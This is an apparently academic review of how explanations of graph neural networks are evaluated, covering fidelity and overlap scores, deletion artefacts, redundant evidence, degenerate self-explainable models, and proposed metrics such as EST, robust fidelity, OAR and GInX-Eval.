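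In the Grid-House dataset, class 1 graphs contain both a 3×3 grid and a five-node house, while class 0 graphs contain only one of the two. For class 1, fidelity and overlap rose together across the pairs of models and explainers. For class 0, pairs with high overlap had low fidelity and vice versa, with one partial exception. The explanations with high overlap marked the house or grid, as a person would, while those with high fidelity marked part of the house or grid and part of the random graph around it.

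Longa and colleagues call this behaviour laziness. The models apparently learned to detect the grid and house together, and to predict class 0 whenever they did not find both. They then predict class 0 because something is missing, so an explainer that can only mark what is present cannot mark the reason for the prediction.

One class can score higher than the other even when neither is easier to characterise. In the House-Color dataset, every graph has one house of a single colour, blue for class 0 and green for class 1, and any other houses have random colours. Yet for each pair of model and explainer, at most one class scored high on both measures, and which class it was varied between models. These scores suggest that a model may check for only one of the two colours. A person expects to see the blue house marked in a class 0 graph, but a model that only checks for green houses doesn't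 use it. The explainers' scores are indirect evidence of this. A more direct test would be to repaint the blue house in random colours and see whether the prediction changes.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) recounts a 2021 warning by Faber and colleagues about the same problem. If a GNN outputs one class by default and the other only when it finds a certain motif, no explainer can recover the default class's motif, because the GNN doesn't use that motif to make its prediction.

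The study's Stars dataset is harder to interpret. Each example is a random graph with star-shaped motifs attached, and the label depends on whether there are one, two, or at least three stars. Longa and colleagues gave the trained models the stars without the random graph, and every model predicted "three or four stars", even for a single star. They conclude that the stars are not enough to characterise what the models use. But the models were not trained on stars without a random graph, so the unfamiliar input may explain their predictions.

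Explanation scores also depend on the model's architecture. On graph classification, GCN, one of the simplest GNNs, was the easiest to explain by both overlap and fidelity, averaged over explainers and datasets, and GIN was the hardest. Longa and colleagues suggest that this may be because researchers developed and tested most explainers on GCN. On node classification, GraphSAGE scored best on overlap and GIN on fidelity, so the choice of the most explainable model depends on the measure.

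### Four cases, two pictures

A viewer sees a prediction and a marked part of the graph, but cannot see whether the explainer is faithful or whether the model uses the pattern the viewer expects. In the earlier example, the chemist expects to see a nitro group, but the shortcut is the ring.

| | The model relies on the nitro group | The model relies on the ring |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful explainer** | It marks the nitro group. The chemist trusts the model, correctly. | It marks the ring. The chemist may blame the explainer and miss a fault in the model. |
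| **Unfaithful explainer** | It may mark the ring. The chemist distrusts a sound model. | It may mark the nitro group. The chemist trusts a model that relies on a shortcut. |

The four cases produce only two pictures, and each picture can come from either a faithful or an unfaithful explainer. The most harmful case is an unfaithful explainer that marks the nitro group while the model relies on the ring, because the chemist sees no reason to look further. When a faithful explainer marks the ring, a chemist with good reason to trust it can see that the model is using a shortcut, and only a chemist who doubts the explainer is misled.

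Explanation accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases either, because an explanation that marks the nitro group gets a perfect score whichever part of the molecule the model relies on. Rathee and colleagues use agreement with human reasons to measure how close the model's decision process is to a person's, which works only if the explainer is faithful to the model.

Fidelity could in principle separate the cases, because deleting the nitro group should not change the model's prediction if the model relies on the ring. But deletion also causes problems.

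### What deletion does to a prediction

In the earlier example, the explainer marked three bonds in 4-nitroaniline. Deleting them breaks the molecule into a single carbon atom, a nitro group, and a chain of five carbons with the amino group on the middle one. The result is out of distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. That data contained only whole molecules, so training gives no assurance about the model's output on these fragments.

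In the example, the probability fell from 0.90 to 0.30, and Fidelity+ counts the whole fall of 0.60 as the effect of the marked bonds. Suppose the model would give 0.60 to an ordinary molecule that lacked only the model's evidence. Then half of the fall would come from the lost evidence and half from the strangeness of the fragments, but Fidelity+ cannot separate the two. Some methods use an alternative that *GInX-Eval* mentions, setting an edge's weight to zero instead of removing the edge. But if the model was trained without zero-weight edges, these inputs also differ from its training data.

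Fidelity- has the same problem, because the marked part alone is also a fragment. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) compares the correct explanation of one graph from the synthetic dataset BA-2Motifs with a subgraph ten edits away that contains no information about the label. The two subgraphs had similar Fidelity+ scores, but the uninformative one did better on Fidelity- and on a score that combines both metrics. The paper reports a similar result for a molecule from MUTAG. These are single graphs chosen to illustrate the problem, so they show that such reversals happen but not how often.

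The Stars dataset may show a milder version of this problem. For graphs with three or four stars, the explanations with the highest fidelity marked both the stars and the paths between them. Including the paths reduced the overlap with the annotation, and a person would consider them unnecessary. Explanations with the paths may have had higher fidelity because a connected fragment looks more like the training graphs.

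**Redundant evidence.** Deletion can also fail when the remaining graph looks ordinary. If a model calls a molecule mutagenic whenever it finds a nitro group, and a molecule has two, deleting only one leaves the prediction unchanged.

| Deleted part | Probability afterwards (invented) | Fidelity+ |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.95 | – |
| first nitro group | 0.95 | 0 |
| second nitro group | 0.95 | 0 |
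| both | 0.10 | 0.85 |

When a molecule contains two groups that are each enough to produce the prediction, a chemist would accept either as the explanation. But each group gets the same Fidelity+ as an irrelevant atom, because the prediction stays the same when only one is removed. Chaszczewicz reports that this was one of Faber and colleagues' objections to evaluating explainers by deletion. An explainer can only get a good Fidelity+ by marking both groups, which makes the explanation larger and its sparsity worse.

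Fidelity- leads to the opposite conclusion. If either group alone keeps the probability at 0.95, each has a perfect score of zero. A low Fidelity- with a Fidelity+ near zero therefore suggests redundancy, but it could also mean that the model gives the same answer to almost any input. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) found faithfulness measures unreliable for a model that predicted the majority class too often.

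Redundancy can also occur within a motif. In the simplest of Longa and colleagues' datasets, positive graphs contain a 3×3 grid and the random part contains no squares, so one of the grid's four small squares is enough to identify the class. An explainer that marked only the four edges of one square would find only a third of the grid's twelve edges.

**Size.** Large explanations have an advantage in all tests of sufficiency. These tests keep the marked part of the graph and change or remove the rest, so a larger marked part leaves less to change. In the extreme case, the whole graph is marked and Fidelity- is perfect.

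In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) call a subgraph a prime implicant explanation if it guarantees the prediction no matter what else from the graph is added to it, and no smaller part of it does the same. They prove that an explanation gets the maximum sufficiency score exactly when it contains a prime implicant explanation, so adding more nodes and edges doesn't lower the score. If one nitro group guarantees the prediction, then the nitro group alone, the nitro group with half of the ring, and the entire molecule all get the maximum score.

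Fidelity- is less regular, since it tests only one fragment, and adding an edge to that fragment can lower the probability. Larger fragments still have an advantage, because they tend to look more like the training graphs. But people usually want an explanation to pick out particular parts of the graph, which an explanation that marks nearly everything fails to do.

### Self-explainable models whose explanations explain nothing

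The usual remedy for oversized explanations is to penalise size. In models that produce their own explanations, this can cause a different failure.

In a self-explainable GNN, an extractor $e$ selects a subgraph $R=e(G)$, which serves as the explanation, and a classifier $g$ predicts the label from that subgraph alone, so that $f(G)=g(e(G))$. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* tested several such models and found that their explanations were far from perfectly faithful, even though the classifier receives only the subgraph, and that faithfulness varied between tasks.

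Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, identify the extreme case, an explanation unrelated to how the model reached its answer. Their example is a dataset called RBGV. Each graph has red and blue nodes connected at random, and the label is 1 if blue nodes outnumber red ones and 0 otherwise. Every graph also has one green and one violet node, both unconnected and irrelevant to the label. Now consider this extractor:

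$$e(G)=\begin{cases}\text{green node} & \text{if } \#\text{red}\ge\#\text{blue}\\ \text{violet node} & \text{if } \#\text{blue}>\#\text{red}\end{cases}$$

The extractor counts the red and blue nodes itself, then gives a green node as the explanation if the answer is 0 and a violet node if it is 1. The classifier converts that colour back into the answer, so the model is always right. Someone who reads the explanation will conclude that green and violet matter, and will learn nothing about red and blue.

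The paper's main theorem generalises the example. Suppose that every graph contains the same set of nodes, one for each class (an "anchor set"), that a fixed rule determines the labels, and that the extractor's importance scores are all-or-nothing. Then some extractor picks the anchor node $z_y$ for every graph with label $y$, some classifier turns $z_y$ back into $y$, and together they achieve the lowest possible expected loss. The theorem covers five published designs (GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN). For designs that penalise the size of the explanation, neither part of the loss can improve, because the model makes no errors and no explanation can be smaller than a single node.

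These explanations are certainly unfaithful, because the anchor nodes are the same in every graph and a model that relied on them alone could not predict the label. The explanations are also arbitrary, since swapping green and violet in both parts gives an equally good model with the opposite explanations. Whoever trains a model can use the same weakness to produce misleading explanations on purpose, for instance to hide the model's use of a protected attribute.

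The theorem shows only that such solutions exist, and training might never find them. To check whether it does, Azzolin and colleagues trained three designs with their normal losses on RBGV, MUTAG, MNISTsp and SST2P. MNISTsp contains images of handwritten digits turned into graphs, and SST2P contains sentences labelled by sentiment, each with a comma and a full stop added.

They evaluated the explanations with a new metric, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which considers every graph that lies between the explanation and the full graph:

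$$\text{EST}(R,G)=\max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\big(g(e(G)),\,g(e(G'))\big)$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between two predictions. The test keeps the explanation, restores different combinations of parts from the rest of the input, and records the largest change in the prediction. The explanation fails if any combination changes the predicted class. Trying every combination would take too long, so in practice the test samples a limited number.

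RBGV shows why the wider search helps. Take a graph with more red nodes than blue, whose explanation is the green node. Fidelity- keeps only the green node, which leaves no red or blue nodes. That counts as a tie, so the model still answers 0 and the explanation passes. A test that only removes edges never changes the number of red or blue nodes, so it passes both kinds of explanation. EST eventually tries the green, violet and blue nodes without the red ones. The model's answer then changes to 1, so the test rejects the explanation.

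The table gives the percentage of explanations that each test rejected. It omits two models that failed to learn their task. "Edge removal" is a variant of Fidelity- that deletes random edges outside the explanation.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | EST | Fidelity- | Edge removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.0 | 6.2 |
| RBGV | DIR | 98.0 | 70.2 | 27.7 | 30.3 |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | 54.1 | 77.6 |
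| MNISTsp | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 | 95.5 |
| MUTAG | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | 50.7 | 36.8 |
| MUTAG | SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | 61.9 | 50.3 |
| SST2P | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SST2P | DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | 37.8 | 14.4 |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 4.4 |

Explanations of this kind arose without manipulation. DIR and SMGNN marked green and violet nodes on RBGV, SMGNN marked the background of the digits, and DIR marked punctuation and filler words in the sentences. On MUTAG, GSAT and SMGNN marked individual atoms that carry little information about the class, instead of chemical groups. But training often led to good solutions too. GSAT marked the digits, and SMGNN marked emotional words in the sentences.

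Fidelity- and edge removal missed many of the bad explanations. For DIR on the sentences, edge removal rejected 14% of them, while EST rejected about half. Fidelity- was also erratic, with a standard deviation of 45 points on its 54% rejection rate for SMGNN on RBGV. EST did not always do much better, however, since edge removal rejected almost as many of SMGNN's explanations on the digits.

The experimental conditions made such failures more likely than in ordinary use. The researchers tuned the models to give small explanations, and cut the share of nodes DIR could use from 50% to 1% on RBGV and from 60% to 10% on SST2P. RBGV and SST2P also contain anchor nodes by design. MUTAG and MNISTsp are better evidence that the problem can arise in data that wasn't designed to cause it.

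EST accepted nearly all of GSAT's explanations of digits and SMGNN's explanations of sentences, which also looked sensible. This is better evidence for EST than a high rejection rate, since a test that rejected everything would reach 100%. EST can still reject a faithful explanation, because the partial graphs may be out of distribution. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because they consider trusting an unfaithful explanation worse than rejecting a faithful one.

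EST also favours large explanations. As an explanation grows, fewer graphs lie between it and the full graph, so the maximum can only stay the same or fall. GSAT scored zero on the sentences because it marked every word, so there was nothing left to vary in the test. As Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge, EST detects explanations that omit something important, but not those that include irrelevant material.

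A person would reject a comma as the explanation for a film review's sentiment, which is a better judgement than Fidelity- often gave. But they would reject it because it is implausible, so they would reject it even if the model really had learned to rely on commas.

### Faithfulness has conflicting definitions

So far, the scores have failed to measure what they should. Scores can also disagree because they measure different things, even when every prediction they use is sound.

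The 2025 paper by Azzolin and colleagues gives a simple example. A model answers "yes" if a graph contains at least one edge, and it is given a triangle. Under one natural definition, the best explanation is the smallest subgraph that still gets the same answer, so any single edge of the triangle qualifies.

Another definition says that a faithful explanation must be both sufficient and necessary. The paper scores these properties as

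$$\text{Suf}(R)=e^{-p},\qquad \text{Nec}(R)=1-e^{-q}$$

where $p$ is how often the answer changes when something perturbs the rest of the graph, and $q$ is how often it changes when something perturbs the explanation. Faithfulness is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is zero if either is zero. For a single edge, $p=0$ and sufficiency is 1. But deleting that edge leaves two others, so $q=0$, necessity is 0, and faithfulness is 0. This proves the paper's theorem that a smallest explanation can have no faithfulness at all.

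If the explanation contains all three edges and the perturbation deletes them all, sufficiency is still 1, necessity is about 0.63 and faithfulness is about 0.77. The first definition therefore gives the higher score to one edge, while the second gives it to all three. Most people would point to just one edge if asked to show that the graph has an edge. The conflict again comes from redundancy. The paper proves that an explanation has non-zero necessity only if it overlaps with every prime implicant explanation, which here means marking every edge.

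The smallest explanation can also look wrong. Suppose a model answers "no" if any node is isolated, and a graph has three nodes, two of them joined. A person would point to the third node to explain the answer. But any of the three nodes is isolated when given to the model alone, so the model still answers "no". By the first definition, either of the joined nodes is therefore just as good an explanation.

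In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that three widely used criteria can each rank a different explanation of the same output highest. In their example, the model's score is 20 with all four features present. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Each explanation gives every feature an importance, and the two features with the highest importance count as marked.

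| Importance of features 1–4 | Marked | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Infidelity is the average squared difference between each stated importance and the actual fall in the score. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are Fidelity- and Fidelity+ computed for a single input. A different explanation scores best on each criterion.

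The model in this example isn't pathological, since adding a feature never lowers its score. The conflict arises because feature 1 matters mostly in combination with other features. Removing it lowers the score by 12 points, but features 1 and 2 alone yield a score of only 1. The proof shows that such reversals are possible, but not how common they are. It concerns feature-based explanations in general, although nothing in it excludes graphs.

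Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation must be accurate, but marking a set of features doesn't specify the claim being made about them. The claim might be that the prediction depends on these features, or that they are enough to produce it. One can be true when the other is false, so better measurement won't remove the disagreement. On this view, one has to decide what the explanation is for and choose the criterion accordingly.

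Their main application is lending, where US law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values, which SubgraphX also uses, split the joint effect equally, so each of the first two factors gets 2. A notice listing the top two reasons would then name missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named reasons. The notice would therefore not help an applicant who wants to know what to fix, even though it divides responsibility for the score accurately.

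### What the viewer brings

People sometimes disagree with a score even when both the score and the explanation are sound. A marked ring of carbon and nitrogen means little to someone who doesn't know chemistry, as Yuan and colleagues noted about their own molecules. A ring drawn as a hexagon is also much easier to recognise than the same ring drawn as a tangle. Most evidence that presentation matters for graph explanations is indirect, such as the preference for text over drawings in Armgaan and colleagues' survey.

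Even an expert may be able to read a drawing in more than one way. Longa and colleagues compared two explainers on the same model, using the Stars dataset. One explainer gave the most importance to the centre of each star, and the other gave it the least. Both picked out the stars, and their fidelity and overlap scores were almost the same. Longa and colleagues saw no clear way to decide which was correct.

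How convincing an explanation looks is also a poor test of its faithfulness. The best-known evidence comes from a 2018 study of image classifiers by Adebayo and colleagues, which Chaszczewicz describes. They trained a model on handwritten digits with random labels, so it could do no better than guess. Many explainers still produced sensible pictures of a zero for it, much like those for a properly trained model, and anyone judging by eye would have approved them. Some numerical comparisons did detect differences between pictures that looked alike, so here the scores were more reliable than the viewer.

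A 2021 study by Yona and Greenfeld qualified this result. According to Chaszczewicz, it showed that failing a related check, which randomises the model's weights, doesn't prove that an explainer ignores the model in general. The structure of a network can produce explanation-like pictures for particular tasks. This somewhat weakens the case against the explainers, but it gives viewers no more reason to judge explanations by how they look.

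Still, people want explanations for a purpose, such as finding a fault in a model or deciding whether to act on its output, and an explanation that nobody can use has failed however faithful it is. Chaszczewicz similarly argues that even a perfect metric would not be enough. If people use an explanation by looking at it, the conclusions they draw have to help with their task.

She also cites a 2022 proof by Bilodeau and colleagues about explainers that satisfy two common axioms, completeness and linearity. With such explainers, users cannot in general do better than random guessing at tasks like spotting a feature the model wrongly relies on. Integrated Gradients satisfies both axioms, and it had the best faithfulness score on all three of Agarwal and colleagues' sets of molecules.

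The argument and the reply can both be right, because the explanations that convince people are not always the ones that help them, as in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. The reply therefore supports measuring how well people perform with an explanation, not whether they find it convincing. Experiments that measure this are expensive and sensitive to their design. Chaszczewicz describes two on credit card fraud that used the same experts and problem but slightly different set-ups. Explanations improved results in one and made no significant difference in the other.

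## Can better scores replace annotated explanations?

Most responses to these problems try to repair the automatic scores rather than annotate more data, with good reason. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis* that annotated explanations take a lot of labour to produce and usually don't exist. A bank that monitors transactions with a GNN may know which ones were fraudulent, but it has no record of which edges made them fraudulent. Annotations can also be the wrong standard if, as Nerini and colleagues argue, explanations should reflect whatever the model has learned. A score that needs only the model would work on any graph, and it could give a high rating to a faithful explanation of a shortcut.

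The difficulty is knowing whether such a score works. Most of the proposals below answer this by comparing the score with annotated explanations.

### Deleting less

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* proposes deleting only a little at a time, which keeps the graphs closer to the training data. Let $R$ be the marked part of a graph $G$, and let $E_\alpha(S)$ be a random selection from the edges in $S$ that includes each edge with probability $\alpha$. The robust scores are

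$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+}=\mathbb{E}\big[f(G)_y-f(G\setminus E_{\alpha_1}(R))_y\big]$$

$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-}=\mathbb{E}\big[f(G)_y-f(R\cup E_{\alpha_2}(G\setminus R))_y\big]$$

The robust scores equal the ordinary fidelity scores when $\alpha_1=1$ and $\alpha_2=0$. Setting $\alpha_1=0$ and $\alpha_2=1$ leaves the graph unchanged, which avoids out-of-distribution inputs but makes both scores always zero. The paper uses $\alpha_1=0.1$ and $\alpha_2=0.9$, so robust Fidelity+ removes about a tenth of the marked edges, and robust Fidelity- keeps the marked edges and about nine tenths of the others. Each score is an average over 50 random samples.

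The changes can be very small. In 4-nitroaniline, 73% of the samples for robust Fidelity+ would delete none of the three marked bonds ($0.9^3$). The scores are therefore useful for ranking explanations of the same graph, but a value of 0.05 means little by itself.

To test the scores, the researchers corrupted annotated motifs by dropping up to 90% of the motif's edges and adding up to 90% of the edges outside it. They correlated each score with the edit distance between the corrupted explanation and the true motif. Ideally, Fidelity+ falls as the distance grows (a correlation of −1) and Fidelity- rises (+1).

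| Model | Dataset | Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity+ | Fidelity- | Robust Fidelity- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN | Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| GCN | BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN | MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN | Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 | −0.229 | 1.000 |
| GIN | Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |
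| GIN | BA-2Motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| GIN | MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |

These are Spearman rank correlations. In seven of the eight rows, the robust scores rank the explanations almost perfectly, while ordinary fidelity is often useless for ranking them.

The test is easier than it looks, though. The researchers computed each correlation with the share of added edges held fixed, then averaged the results. Within each correlation, the explanations differ only in how much of the motif is missing, so the better ones are always larger. A score that only rewarded size would also get a perfect result. Ordinary fidelity had the same advantage and still failed, so partial deletion does fix something. But the test can't show whether the robust scores penalise irrelevant edges, and the researchers say that these scores ignore the size of the explanation. The test also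 didn't include any real explainers.

On Tree-Grid with GIN, every score ranked the explanations backwards. The paper suggests that GIN generalises poorly on this task. If so, the model may not rely on the grid, which would make the annotation the wrong reference and could make a low score for the grid correct. The experiment doesn't show whether the scores failed or the annotation was the wrong reference.

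The evidence for using the values 0.1 and 0.9 also comes from annotated data. The researchers tried five settings and found the best agreement with the annotated motifs at these two values. On Tree-Cycles, the correlation for robust Fidelity+ changed sign once $\alpha_1$ rose above 0.2, which could not be detected on a dataset without annotations.

The paper also proves that robust fidelity behaves well under certain assumptions. It defines a marked part of the graph as a good explanation if, once we know the graph contains that part, the rest of the graph adds almost no information about the prediction. This statistical requirement is weaker than faithfulness. Suppose every molecule with a nitro group also has a certain ring, and the model uses only the ring. The prediction is then the same for every molecule with a nitro group, so the nitro group satisfies the definition even though the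 model never uses it.

### Disturbing everything except the explanation

Fang and colleagues reached a similar procedure by starting from adversarial robustness. They asked for the minimum number of edges outside the explanation that someone would have to add or delete to change the predicted class. This number should be large for a good explanation. But it is hard to find, and if the explanation is good enough, no such change may exist. So they instead measure how much the prediction changes when they randomly add or delete edges outside the explanation.

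Their score, OAR (short for "OOD-resistant adversarial robustness"), works as follows:

1. Train a second network, a variational graph autoencoder, to compress and reconstruct the graphs in the dataset.
2. Hold the explanation fixed and delete a set number of edges at random from the rest of the graph. Repeat this to get many damaged copies $G'_i$.
3. Record the probability that the GNN gives to the original class $c$ on each copy, and the autoencoder's reconstruction loss $L_i$. A high loss suggests that the copy is unlike the training data.
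4. Average the probabilities, giving less weight to the unusual copies:

$$s=\sum_i w_i\, f(G'_i)_c,\qquad w_i=\frac{1/L_i}{\sum_j 1/L_j}$$

A simpler version, SimOAR, leaves out the autoencoder, deletes only a small share of the edges and takes a plain average, which makes it almost the same as robust Fidelity-. It takes about a millisecond per graph, roughly six to eight times as long as ordinary deletion. Fang and colleagues recommend replacing deletion scores with SimOAR, partly because it avoids the autoencoder, another black box that users would have to trust.

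They ran six explainers on four annotated datasets, ranked them by average recall against the annotations, and checked which scores gave the same ranking. "Marked part alone" in the table is the probability that the GNN gives to the original class when its input is only the marked part. DSE is an earlier score, computed after a generative model fills in the rest of the graph.

| Dataset | Marked part alone | DSE | OAR | SimOAR |
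|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA3 (synthetic) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| TR3 (synthetic) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| MNIST-sp (digits) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| MUTAG (molecules) | 0.73 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The paper calls these values Kendall correlations, but they are the share of the 15 possible pairs of explainers that both rankings put in the same order. Chance level is 0.5, not 0, and ordinary deletion scored below it on the digits. A standard Kendall correlation would be twice the value minus one, so 0.93 corresponds to about 0.87 and 0.33 to about −0.33.

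This is better evidence than the test of robust fidelity, because it uses real explainers. A random ranking of six explainers has a 1 in 720 chance of being perfect, and OAR's ranking was perfect twice. Fang and colleagues also scored random subgraphs that contained different shares of the annotated part but were all the same size, so none had the advantage of being larger. OAR and SimOAR still followed recall much more closely than the older scores did. Among the subgraphs that overlapped most with the annotation, the older scores fell as recall rose.

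Agreement is weaker for single explanations than for the averages of whole explainers. On four node classification datasets, including BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles, OAR's agreement with recall was between 0.44 and 0.56, compared with 0.30 to 0.41 for ordinary deletion. If these figures are also the share of pairs ranked in the same order, OAR's agreement is close to chance. A score that is good enough for choosing an explainer can therefore be a poor guide to whether to trust the explanation of one transaction.

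Fang and colleagues also ran a study with people, which is rare in this literature. Each of 100 volunteers saw five digits from MNIST-sp as graphs, with the predicted class, and ranked five random subgraphs of each by how well they explained the prediction. They report that OAR and SimOAR agreed best with these rankings, but they show only example pictures and give no correlations, so the size of the agreement is unknown. Digits are also easy for anyone to recognise, unlike mutagenic groups.

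Damaging a graph only lightly doesn't help when it contains the model's evidence twice. Take the earlier molecule with two nitro groups, where either one is enough for a probability of 0.95 and the probability is 0.10 without them. Suppose an explainer marks an irrelevant bond. If each unmarked bond survives with probability 0.9 and the model needs all three bonds of a group, at least one group stays intact in about 93% of the damaged copies, and the average probability is about 0.89. Marking one nitro group gives 0.95, so the correct explanation scores only slightly better than the irrelevant one. Robust Fidelity- and SimOAR both have this problem, and they also give better scores to larger explanations, as ordinary Fidelity- does.

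Even a slightly altered graph may be unrealistic. Fang and colleagues note that deleting a single edge can cause a large distribution shift, because an edge is either present or absent. For example, removing one bond from a carbon ring leaves an invalid molecule. OAR can give such graphs less weight, but SimOAR weights all altered graphs equally.

### Letting the model adapt

*GInX-Eval* deletes as much as ordinary fidelity does, but trains the model further on the damaged graphs so that they stop being unfamiliar. For each share $t$ from 10% to 90%, it removes the edges that the explainer considers most important from every training and test graph. It then fine-tunes the GNN on the new training graphs and measures its accuracy on the new test graphs:

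$$\text{GInX}(t)=1-\text{TestAcc}(t)$$

A high score means that the model could not do without the removed edges. A second score checks whether the explainer ordered the edges well, by giving more weight to early losses of accuracy:

$$\text{EdgeRank}=\sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\,\ldots,\,0.8}(1-t)\,\big(\text{GInX}(t+0.1)-\text{GInX}(t)\big)$$

A 0.3 fall in accuracy adds 0.3 to the score if it happens once the first tenth of the edges has been removed, but only 0.06 if it happens in the last step.

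The paper validates this with three artificial explainers. "Truth" marks the annotated edges as important, "Inverse" ranks all other edges first, and "Random" assigns importance at random. The dataset is BA-HouseGrid, where the label depends on whether a graph contains a grid or a house. With fine-tuning, accuracy dropped sharply for Truth after 10% of the edges were removed, began to fall for Random after 20%, and did not fall for Inverse. Without fine-tuning, it fell for all three, so the damaged graphs were unfamiliar enough to hurt the model even when the motif was intact.

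On every annotated dataset except Benzene, removing random edges did about as much damage overall as removing the annotated ones. The paper's explanation is that informative edges depend on each other, so losing a few at random can be as bad as losing them all. That may well be right, but the result also weakens the paper's best-known finding, that Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion (which deletes one edge at a time), PGExplainer and RCExplainer are no better than random. If the annotated explanations are hardly better than random either, a method's failure to beat random is only weak evidence that its explanations are poor.

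On real datasets, there is also little for the score to measure. On MUTAG, accuracy was still about 85% after half of the edges were changed at random. On a set of digit graphs, the score changed by only about 0.01, perhaps because the node features carry most of the information.

A more basic problem is that the fine-tuned model is not the model being explained. Suppose again that a model relies on the ring while the nitro group predicts the label just as well. If an explainer correctly marks the ring, GInX-Eval removes the ring's edges, the fine-tuned model learns to use the nitro group, and accuracy stays the same. GInX-Eval would then rate a faithful explanation as uninformative. It measures how much information about the label is in the removed edges but not in the remaining ones, which depends more on the data than on the original model.

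Fine-tuning at every level takes a lot of computation, so the paper proposes GInX-Eval for validating other metrics, not for routine scoring. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* objects that outsiders often cannot retrain the model they want to explain. The GInX-Eval paper claims that the method works with models available only through an interface, but this is true only if the interface allows fine-tuning.

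Because explainers mark very different numbers of edges, the paper also uses annotations to choose the removal share at which it compares them. It sets this share close to the average size of the annotated explanations, for example 0.2 for Benzene and 0.1 for MUTAG. BBBP has no annotations, so the researchers simply chose 0.3.

### Combining necessity and sufficiency

Other researchers accept deletion and try to combine its results into a score that can be used on its own. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) describes two quantities that many of them start from, the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS). For the predicted class, PN is another name for the accuracy version of Fidelity+, and PS is one minus the accuracy version of Fidelity-.

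Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, combine the two sides in the characterization score, a weighted harmonic mean:

$$\text{charact}=\frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\text{Fid+}}+\dfrac{w_-}{1-\text{Fid-}}}$$

The weights add up to 1, and a user who cares more about necessity can increase $w_+$. With equal weights, the score is the harmonic mean of PN and PS, so it is low whenever either is low. In the example with two nitro groups, marking only one group gives a PN of 0 and therefore a score of 0, while marking both gives a score of 1. Only an explanation with the complete set of reasons scores well, which resolves the conflict between Fidelity+ and Fidelity-.

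Amara and colleagues compared twelve methods on node classification, with explanations of ten edges. Most were good at finding sufficient explanations, but few were good at finding necessary ones. On ten real graphs, the best method overall was Saliency, a simple gradient method. On a graph of eBay transactions with 289,000 nodes, where the task was to explain correctly detected frauds, GNNExplainer was by far the best. People who argue against annotations have this sort of comparison in mind, since nobody had annotated the frauds. But the best method changed with the data, and without a reference we can't say whether GNNExplainer really explains fraud better or only performs better under deletion on this graph.

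On synthetic graphs with planted motifs, personalized PageRank came first both by characterization score, which needs no annotations, and by overlap with the annotated motif. But PageRank doesn't use the trained model. It ranks edges by how easily a random walk from the target node reaches them, and it scores well because the motif in these datasets lies right around the target node. It did not do well on the real graphs, where Saliency came first, and Saliency had one of the lowest overlaps on every synthetic dataset. So the two scores can agree on planted motifs even when the method they both rank first contains no information about the model.

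### A framework that uses no annotations at all

Nerini and colleagues go furthest in this direction. Their July 2026 framework has four measures and scores marked edges and marked features separately.

- **Stability** compares repeated explanations of the same prediction. It is 1 if they are always identical.
- **Effective Compactness** counts how many edges have to go, in the explainer's order of importance, before the prediction changes. It stops at 100, on the grounds that nobody can inspect more than that. For features, the framework replaces values with those of a typical example from another class.
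- **Pertinence** compares the explainer's order with random orders. It is the share of steps at which the explainer's order has lowered the model's output further.
- **Time** is how long the explanation takes to compute.

If $C_{del}(k)$ is the model's output after $k$ deletions in the explainer's order, $C_{rand}(k)$ is the same for a random order, and $K$ is the Effective Compactness, then

$$\text{Pertinence}=\text{average of}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\big[C_{del}(k)<C_{rand}(k)\big]$$

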